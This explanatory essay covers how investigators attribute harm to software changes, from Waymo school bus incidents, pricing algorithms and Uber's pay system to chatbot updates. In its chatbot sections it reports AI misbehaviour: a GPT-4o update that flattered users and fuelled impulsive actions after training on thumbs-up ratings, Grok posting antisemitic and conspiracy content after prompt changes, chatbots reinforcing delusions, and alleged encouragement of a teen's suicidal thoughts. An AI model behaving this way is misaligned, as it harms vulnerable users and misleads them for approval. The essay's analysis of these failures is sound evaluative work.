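At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. Bus video shows that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. From outside, this looks like the recalled fault, in which a car stops for a bus and sets off too early.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the waiting car contacted remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless cars from a distance. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

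The agent's wrong answer seems to pass the but-for test, since the car would presumably have kept waiting if the agent had answered yes. If so, even a perfect correction to the August software could not have prevented the violation. But these findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The software may also have contributed. A system that recognised the flashing lights with confidence would not have needed to query the agent, and one designed to check the answer against its own camera data might have done so.

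### When harm continues after a fix

Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a rash often stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. An investigator can reason about a software fix in the same way, but a continuing problem is harder to interpret than it looks. The district's police chief concluded from the violation on 1 December that Waymo's changes had not resolved the issue. That was true of the district's issue, which was cars passing buses. It doesn't follow that the fault in the recall was still present. There are at least three possibilities, and each would leave a different record:

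| Explanation | What the incident's records would show |
|---|---|
| The car did not have the fix | An old software version |
| The fix failed | The corrected version, and a car that again decided it was obstructing another vehicle |
| A second cause was at work | The corrected version, and a different reason for driving on, such as an agent's wrong answer |

The bus video is compatible with all three. Later violations do not rule out the August release as the cause of the earlier ones, because the same behaviour can have different causes on different days.

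If the violations had stopped, the result would also have been ambiguous, because the November release contained other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses. Replaying the recorded encounters would be a better test. If a car waits correctly with the release before August, drives on with the August release, and waits again when only the relevant correction is added, the August change is very likely responsible.

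NHTSA (2025) had asked Waymo for most of the necessary records in a letter on 3 December, almost six weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. For each incident, the agency requested the exact software version, the time of any request the car made for remote help, and video from 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. It also requested a reconstruction showing the paths the software planned and the movements it predicted for other road users, which could show whether the recalled fault had recurred. Waymo must also list relevant changes to the system with their dates and state how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus. With these answers, the agency could calculate violations per encounter for each software version and sort the violations by cause.

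Eleven months later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

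Most of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if it worked. If the count runs from the August release to the opening of the query, it covers about 13 school weeks before the remedy was complete and roughly 35 after. With no improvement, nearly three quarters of the incidents would fall in the later period. If only a bare majority did, the weekly rate would have dropped by about 60%. The public can't tell which is closer to the truth because the agency's filing marks the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

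Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the claim covers only ticketed violations. The NTSB was still investigating in November. If the violations have stopped, both agencies will need the dates of Waymo's later software releases, and of any changes to how its remote agents work, to find out why.

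## When does an uneven rollout reveal the cause?

Waymo's faulty August release reached its cars over several weeks, so an outsider who knew which cars had it could have compared them with the rest in the same city at the same time. An uneven rollout is a natural experiment if its order is unrelated to other causes of the harm. Researchers usually analyse such rollouts with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in outcomes in the unaffected group from the change in outcomes in the affected group.

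Suppose the invented carmaker sends its update to one region in March and to another in May. Injuries per month before and after the March release are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the update | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Region still waiting | 10 | 12 | +2 |

effect = (16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4

Injuries rose by six a month in the first region after the release, but they also rose by two a month in the region still waiting for the update, perhaps because of bad weather. The update's estimated effect is therefore four extra injuries a month, rather than the six a simple before-and-after comparison would give. For a typical person injured in the first region after the release, the probability of causation is at least 4/16, or 0.25.

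Because the two regions in the example start at the same level, comparing absolute changes gives the same effect as comparing proportional changes. When starting levels differ, analysts often have to choose between the two methods. If injuries in the waiting region had risen from 20 to 24, subtracting the absolute changes would give an effect of 6 − 4 = 2. But that rise is 20%, and the same percentage rise would have taken the first region from 10 injuries to 12. The first region had 16, so the effect would again be 4. Proportions usually make more sense for regions of different sizes, but the analyst should choose a method before seeing which one gives the larger effect.

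### What the method assumes

The estimate is only as good as four assumptions, each of which an investigator can at least partly check.

| Assumption | How it could fail | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends: without the update, injuries in both regions would have changed equally | Traffic was already growing faster in the first region | Compare the regions over many earlier months, or pretend the update came a year earlier and see whether an "effect" appears |
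| No anticipation: nobody reacted before the release | Drivers read the announcement and began to trust the system more | Look for a shift between the announcement and the release |
| No spillover: the update did not affect the waiting region | Updated cars crossed the border and hit people there | Compare districts near the border with distant ones |
| No other change at the same moment | The first region raised its speed limit in March | Search for new laws and other releases, and test injuries that the update could not affect, such as those in parked cars |

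Investigators cannot fully test the parallel trends assumption, because it concerns what would have happened afterward without the release. Outcomes in two regions can move together for years and then diverge for a reason unrelated to software. Similar past trends are also weak evidence when the history is short or erratic, because real differences are hard to see.

A second release date makes other causes easier to rule out. If a change is released in one region in March and in another in May, and injuries jump in each region at its release, a rival explanation has to account for both jumps.

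### Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

In the carmaker example, the investigator knows who received the change, but economists studying petrol prices in Germany did not know which stations had. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German stations in 2017, and competition authorities feared that such software would raise prices. If a station's software matches a rival's price cut within minutes, the rival gains few customers by cutting, and prices can stay high without any agreement between the owners. The harm is that drivers pay more for fuel.

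In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) tested this with price data from 2016 to 2018. German stations have had to report price changes to a government unit in real time since 2013, so the researchers had detailed price data. However, they had no record of which stations used the software or when they started.

They therefore inferred adoption from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of the study under the same title, describe four markers that should shift when software takes over:

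- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of response to a competitor's price change
- the response to shocks in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

For each marker at each station, the researchers tested every week as a possible break. They used the F-statistic, which measures how much better two patterns, one before that week and one after it, fit the data than a single pattern does. The week with the highest F-statistic was the best candidate for a break. Because one marker can shift for many reasons, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if the best candidates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this rule.

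Even a series that only fluctuates at random has a week when it appears to change most, so some stations must have met the rule by chance. But most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market, and random breaks would not be expected to cluster then. It is harder to rule out that a brand's staff changed how they set prices by hand that summer, because that could have produced the same pattern.

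### Stations that chose to adopt

Nobody assigned the software to stations at random. An owner might have bought it because local competition was weak, in which case high margins would have led to the software and not the reverse. (A margin is the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price.)

To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which influences whether a station adopts the software but has no other connection to its margins. They chose adoption by the station's brand. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, as some brands did with electronic payment, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that appeared to have adopted. In effect, they compared stations whose brand seemed to be promoting the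 software with stations whose brand did not.

This removes the problem of individual owners' choices, but if a brand launched a loyalty scheme or a new pricing strategy along with the software, the comparison would attribute the effects of both to the software. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), also used local broadband quality as an instrument, because most such software runs over the internet. The effects were similar though somewhat larger, which is reassuring because a loyalty scheme has no obvious link to broadband.

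### What happened to margins

The average rise in margins after adoption was about 15%, but it depended heavily on the competition.

| Stations or markets | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations | About +15% |
| Adopting stations with no local competitor | No detectable change |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some of which adopted | No detectable change |
| Markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted | +36% |

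The 36% figure, about 3 cents a litre, comes from *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (Friberg 2024), a report for Sweden's competition authority that describes the published study. The figure does not apply to Germany as a whole, because markets with two or three stations contain only 29% of German stations, and in many of those markets not every station adopted.

The table shows that margins did not rise at stations without competitors. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, it should have raised them there too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. The way stations responded to rivals is also consistent with this. Where all competing stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to respond to a price rise.

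The full effect took more than a year to appear after every station in a market had adopted. An investigator who compared the month before adoption with the month after would probably have missed it. Some AI changes may also do harm gradually, and a comparison that lasts only as long as a short rollout could miss that harm.

Friberg points out the study's main weakness: the researchers never observed when stations adopted pricing software or what type they used. Some or most of it may have followed fixed rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. The study is therefore good evidence that a shift in pricing behaviour around 2017 raised margins where stations competed, but weaker evidence that artificial intelligence was responsible.

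Sweden offers a partial check because companies there had to tell the authority which stations used which software and when. The data in Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* (2025) run from January 2021 to August 2023, and a handful of stations, all in one chain, switched to AI pricing in 2022. These stations began to change prices much more often and by smaller amounts, which supports the idea that adoption leaves a visible trace. But their margins were slightly lower than those of comparable stations. They also charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

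The Swedish and German results are compatible. So few Swedish stations used AI that hardly any can have competed with each other, and in Germany margins in small markets rose only where every station had adopted it. The Swedish stations had also used AI for less than two years. Still, the Swedish study, the only one of the two that observed adoption directly, did not find the harm that the German study inferred.

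### Uber's pay algorithm

Uber drivers in Britain knew roughly when their pay system had changed but had no unaffected group to compare themselves with. Uber originally calculated fares from time and distance and took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using location, time and other factors, some of which Uber does not disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what their passengers had paid.

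Drivers obtained this information through data-protection law, which entitles people in the UK and the EU to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, requested the records on the drivers' behalf.

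Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no trip number linking payments to fares, so the researchers matched them by time. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, the fare field did not show what the passenger had paid, so the data on Uber's share are missing for the year before the change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
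| Pay per hour driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per driver-hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

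Among 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Because these are the same drivers before and after, a change in who drives for Uber can't explain the fall in their pay.

In response to media reports that its cut could reach 47%, an Uber spokesman said that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had "remained stable for many years". The unchanged mean supports this, but the mean percentage can stay the same while Uber's share of the total money rises. If Uber keeps 25% of a £10 fare and 25% of a £40 fare, it gets £12.50. If it instead keeps 10% of the first and 40% of the second, the mean is still 25%, but Uber gets £17, or 34% of the total. Binns and colleagues found that Uber kept a larger percentage of more expensive fares.

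### What dynamic pricing can be blamed for

Investigators don't need a control group to attribute the variation in Uber's share to the new system. The old system fixed the share, so it could not have produced a 50% share on one trip and a loss on another.

Pay per logged-in hour fell by 14%, but pay per hour of driving fell by only 3%. The rest came from more waiting, as the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on paid work dropped from about 60% to 53%. Waiting also increases when more drivers compete for the same passengers, and drivers told the researchers that thousands of new drivers had joined. Recruitment could therefore most easily explain the largest loss. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting time or predictability.

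The evidence that dynamic pricing made pay harder to predict is weaker than it first appears. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict pay from trip details and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and below 0 for predictions worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, while one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023. They attribute the drop to dynamic pricing. Yet a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024. If dynamic pricing had destroyed the old patterns, these older models should have failed too. The 2022 records may be part of the problem, because Uber changed how it recorded fares and commission that February.

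The sample may also exaggerate the harm, because drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to take part. It covers 258 of roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, all volunteers, and the records come from requests answered after dynamic pricing had begun.

Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by the summer, so for a few months drivers in Leeds or Glasgow could have served as a control group for drivers in London. But Uber published no dates for the other regions, and the researchers had to estimate the end of the rollout from drivers' accounts. After the rollout, there were no unaffected Uber drivers left in Britain to compare against. Drivers for a rival app would be a poor substitute, because drivers and passengers can switch between apps and a change at Uber could therefore affect the rival's drivers too.

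### An AI writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October, and Australians got it in late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, confirmed the dates with the company and used the eleven weeks in between as a natural experiment.

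They preregistered the analysis by filing a plan that named their method and main outcome. This limits the common problem of a researcher trying several control countries, periods and outcomes, finding an effect in one of them by chance, and reporting only that one. They labelled later additions, such as a test of whether petitions had become more alike, as going beyond the plan.

Their model extends the subtraction above to many weeks and several countries:

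Y = α(country) + λ(week) + β × access + error

Y is the outcome in one country in one week, such as the median length of a petition. α is each country's usual level, and λ is the change shared by all countries that week. Access is 1 if the country had the tool and 0 if not, so β is the estimated effect of the tool.

Corpus and colleagues first checked for parallel trends over the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool. Australia passed the check, but New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late, failed it, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The number of people writing petitions had also followed different trends in different countries, so the researchers didn't use difference-in-differences for that outcome.

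| Outcome | Level before | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 |
| Average similarity between petitions (scale of −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.06 |
| Share of petitions with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3) |

The texts clearly changed, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But petitions did not do better. The interval for comments rules out a gain above about 1.3 points but includes both no effect and a loss of six points, so the study shows that the tool didn't help much, but not that it did harm.

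Among people who gained access to the tool between writing two petitions, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second petition. Most of that drop would probably have happened without the tool, because the odds were also 17.5% lower for the second petition among people who had no access for either. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second gives 0.754 / 0.825 ≈ 0.91, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.2.

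The study measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool generated just over half of the petitions written with access to it, so the average effect includes many petitions written without its help. Australians could also have used ChatGPT to write their petitions, but this would not bias the comparison if people in the other countries did so equally often. The researchers found similar levels of AI use before the launch.

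The main remaining weakness is that Australia is the only control country. A disaster or an election there during those eleven weeks could have changed how many comments its petitions received, and the interval does not fully account for this. Such an event could explain a difference of 2.5 points in comments, though it is unlikely to explain why petitions elsewhere suddenly became about 50% longer.

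### What a simultaneous release destroys

If Change.org had launched the tool everywhere on the same day, this study would have been impossible. Researchers could still have compared petitions before and after the launch, but ChatGPT was spreading over the same period and could have explained much of the difference. The main alternative would have been an interrupted time series, which assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the tool. Investigators face the same problem when a company updates a product worldwide overnight, because nobody is left on the old version for comparison.

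A staged release leaves a group without the update for comparison, and it works best if the company picks the order at random. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so investigators don't have to assume, as they would when comparing two countries, that both would have followed the same trend. The stages also have to last long enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose half of a fleet gets an update that doubles the injury rate, and each half drives 25 million miles a week. At the old rate of 0.2 injuries per million miles, the waiting half would average 5 injuries a week and the updated half 10.

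| Length of the stage | Injuries, updated and waiting | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 and 5 | 2 (0.7 to 5.9) |
| 8 weeks | 80 and 40 | 2 (1.4 to 2.9) |

After one week, the doubling could easily be chance. After eight weeks it almost certainly isn't, but by then the update has caused about 40 injuries. When harms are rare, a company would do better to also track warning signs that occur more often, such as hard braking, and stop the release early if they increase.

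Delaying an update that fixes a known danger leaves the waiting group exposed to that danger. Random staging therefore suits new features and routine changes better than urgent repairs.

Many companies already release changes in stages, and outsiders lose the evidence only because they can't see who had which version. Change.org tested its tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. With a record of who had access, researchers could have directly compared users with and without the tool in the same country. Corpus and colleagues instead had to exclude the 82,504 petitions written during those weeks because they didn't know which users had the tool or how many did.

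## How can harm to users be tied to a change in a chatbot?

Most chatbot conversations are private, unlike petitions on Change.org. The harm also happens in two steps. A change alters the chatbot's answers, and those answers then affect what a person believes or does. Investigators have fairly good evidence for the first step in several cases, but much less for the second.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

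In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 24 to 25 April | Sent the new version to all users |
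| 27 April, late at night | Edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April, over about 24 hours | Restored the previous version |

The dates the developer gives are good evidence of when the change happened, but they don't show which version a particular person was using. On 28 April, one user might still have had the new model with the edited prompt while another was already back on the old model.

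OpenAI traced the flattery to training, in which reward signals score the model's responses and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to use memory and newer data better. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

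It is well established that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's explanation of which part of the update was responsible is plausible but much less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one part at a time.

Pre-release testing missed the problem partly because it included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in an A/B test liked it. An A/B test gives a new version to some users and compares them with users on the old one. When users are assigned at random, no design is better at tying a difference to a change, but the test detects only differences in what someone measures. OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery could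 improve all three.

Counting harms directly would not have worked either, because they are too rare. Suppose a serious harm happens to one user in a million each week, and a new version doubles that rate. In a week-long test with 100,000 people on each version, there would be an average of 0.1 harms on the old version and 0.2 on the new.

OpenAI does not estimate in either of its accounts how many people the update harmed. An investigator with access to ChatGPT's logs could compare the share of conversations showing signs of a crisis before, during and after the few days the update was live. This would be more convincing than comparing heavy users with light ones, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot more often, whereas OpenAI's release date did not depend on any user's state of mind. But an investigator could detect only quick effects over such a short period.

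### Two changes to Grok

xAI named more specific causes for two failures of Grok in 2025. Grok replies to users publicly on the social network X, so anyone could read the faulty answers and see when they appeared. In May it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not disclose the wording or who wrote it, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

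On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. the night before had brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system and check whether the behaviour disappears. The results pointed to three instructions, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

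Ablation, which means removing part of a system and testing it again, is a form of counterfactual replay, so xAI had better evidence about the faulty component than OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. Outsiders still had to trust xAI's finding, because xAI did not publish how often Grok produced the harmful replies with and without each line of its instructions.

An outsider going only by the dates might well have blamed a different change, since Elon Musk had announced on 4 July that "we have improved @Grok significantly", as CBS News reported. The published prompts would not have corrected the mistake, because the line about political correctness was missing from their history, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and a record kept this way can omit the change an investigator needs.

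The Grok cases are also simpler because an antisemitic post is itself the harm, so investigators only have to explain the post. With a private conversation, they also have to find out how it affected the user.

### Testing the chatbot that people use

Outsiders can no longer test the withdrawn GPT-4o update, but they can compare versions that are still available. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The study tested each model both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, which most researchers use because it is easier to automate.

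A third model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was open to unusual ideas. It began each conversation with one of 14 opening messages, which included signs of mania, conspiracy theories and homemade scientific theories, and wrote the user's later messages itself. Each opening was used with two models, reached in two ways, which gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For conversations in the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

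Two human assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject to something safer and suggesting outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the human graders' average total score per reply.

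| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Sycophancy only | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Suggesting outside help only | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the app, the harmful score was 5.1 points lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. The approximate 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the published standard errors, is 2.4 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The helpful score was 0.8 points higher, but the interval is −1.1 to 2.7, so it may not have risen at all. The study therefore supports the claim that the new model reduced behaviour that can lead to harm, but it can't show that fewer people came to harm, because no real people took part.

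In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A test with a single question would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

An API test is weak evidence about what a user of the app encountered, even when the model has the same name. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, so an API test would have exaggerated the bad behavior its ordinary users encountered. API tests can also understate a problem. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent four chatbots accounts of personal conflicts and measured how often they sided with the user or softened deserved criticism.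 This sycophancy was 10 to 18 percentage points more common in the app than through the API for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, but 8 points less common for DeepSeek.

### The endpoint that reversed

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August tests by another project, SpiralBench, which had used the same 14 opening messages. In August, the GPT-5 endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed, although the endpoint's name was the same.

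The August results came from a different project, so its methods might explain the difference. GPT-4o serves as a control. Its scores were about the same on both dates, and a change in the simulated user or the grading should probably have altered them too. By the logic of difference-in-differences, the most likely explanation is a change at the GPT-5 endpoint. According to OpenAI's documentation, the endpoint's name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is currently using, so a change of snapshot between the two dates would be unsurprising.

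Only GPT-5 graded this comparison, so it was judging another version of itself. The human graders' October scores also favour helpful behaviour, but by a ratio of only about 2.6. The reversal was found in the API, and nobody ran the same test in the app in August, so it is unknown whether ordinary users experienced a similar shift.

The study's fourteen scenarios with a simulated user may not resemble real conversations, and the team switched off the memory that carries over between chats. The two human graders agreed only moderately on the harmful and helpful totals (a correlation of 0.52) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). An assistant who pasted messages into the app knew which model was replying, which could have influenced the grades. The main results were similar whichever grader the team used, so these weaknesses probably affect the exact scores more than the ranking of the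 models.

### Do sycophantic answers change what people do?

Researchers need human participants to measure how a chatbot's answers affect users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided after being randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with the same model under a prompt that made it more sycophantic.

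The ordinary model was already sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that did not. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because the chats also gave them useful information. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected such advice to push these people further apart. The more sycophantic prompt raised the difference from 29 points to 59 and brought people less close together, but they still ended up no further apart than those who had not chatted.

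The but-for answer again depends on the alternative. Even the more sycophantic version did no detectable damage on this measure compared with no chatbot, but its advice was less corrective than the ordinary version's. The comparison between the two versions supports general causation for an AI change, meaning that editing a prompt to increase sycophancy can alter people's decisions.

These brief choices about money and policy are very different from a mental health crisis in someone who confides in a chatbot every night. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on a more personal subject. People who had talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a past conflict than those who had talked to an AI designed to be the opposite. That result concerns what people said they would do, and because everyone talked to an AI, it can't show how either group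 compares with people who didn't.

Researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot version they expect to be harmful, so to study severe harms they have to rely on changes that companies have already made.

### A companion community after GPT-5

Making a chatbot less sycophantic can also hurt people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, some users felt they had lost a partner. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots. The researchers scored how positive the words were in 41,867 posts and comments, then used an interrupted time series to compare the trends before and after the release.

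The forum's tone had been improving by 0.00017 points a day on a scale from 0 to 1. It changed little immediately after the release but then worsened by 0.00033 points a day, which would put it about 0.05 points below its earlier trend after 100 days. Discussion of model changes jumped at the release. In interviews and survey answers, some users compared the update to having their companion censored or lobotomised, while others liked the new model. One said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

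These results are good evidence that users noticed the change and that many disliked it, but weaker evidence that the release caused the gradual decline in tone. The release was not the only change, since OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users and added new safety restrictions in the autumn, and the study has no comparison forum. The way the researchers collected posts may also have contributed to the decline. Between October and December, they collected the highest-rated posts and the newest ones, along with others from the same users. The later months may therefore contain a larger share of everyday posts, and if popular posts are more cheerful, the average would fall even if the forum's mood had not changed.

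To establish clinical harm, researchers would need health outcomes for forum users whose chatbot changed and for similar people whose chatbot did not. An increase in negative words on the forum is not itself a clinical harm.

### What a transcript proves

A group study can't establish why one particular person died. In lawsuits over a single death, the main evidence is usually the chat transcript. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide that April. In their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, they accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents.

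OpenAI responded the same day with a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, in which it said its priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

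In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), and the families were still in court (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

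The sycophantic update of 24 April can't have contributed to Adam's death, because he died on 11 April. The Raines' suit doesn't depend on that update. *Case Update*, from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o as a product. Blaming a particular change would be harder, because several months of conversations could span more than one version. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024.

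A complete transcript can show what the user disclosed, what the chatbot replied and in what order. In the Raines' case, it could settle much of the dispute over how often ChatGPT suggested that Adam seek help and whether it also discouraged him from doing so. But a transcript records little of what happened outside the chat, such as illness, treatment, or trouble at home or school.

A chatbot could still be a cause of self-harm in a user who had earlier suicidal thoughts, since an existing illness and a harmful conversation can both pass the but-for test. But the earlier thoughts affect the probability of causation. Suppose a new version raises the yearly rate of serious self-harm from 2 to 4 per 10,000 among typical users. The probability that it caused a given case is then at least 0.5. Among users with a history of illness, the rate might already be 20 per 10,000. If the version adds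 the same 2 cases per 10,000 in this group, the minimum probability falls to 2/22, or 0.09. If it doubles their risk too, the minimum remains 0.5. Courts would need to know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, and the studies described above don't measure this.

### What another version would have said

To blame a change rather than the product as a whole, an investigator also has to estimate how the old version would have replied. One way is to give both versions the conversation up to a critical message and collect many replies from each. Suppose the new version gives a harmful reply in 60 runs out of 100 and the old one in 10. The probability that the change was responsible for the harmful reply is then at least 1 − 10/60, or 0.83.

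That figure covers only the reply, not what the user did next. If a court thought there was an even chance that a better reply would have prevented the harm, and the two questions are treated as independent, the probability that the change caused the harm would be between about 0.42 and 0.5, just short of the civil standard. But a long conversation contains many such moments, and a series of harmful replies may have a much larger effect than any one of them.

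As with a replayed car that brakes, a replayed conversation becomes less reliable once the chatbot gives a different reply, because the user would have responded differently. Investigators could simulate the user, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but a simulation can't show what a particular teenager would have done.

Investigators may be unable to reproduce even the first reply from the transcript alone. For the replay, they also need the system prompt, the chatbot's saved memories about the user, the safety filters and a working copy of each version. A court can order a company to preserve chat logs, but the logs are of limited use for this test if the company has deleted the old model.

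## How are the actions of an AI agent reconstructed?

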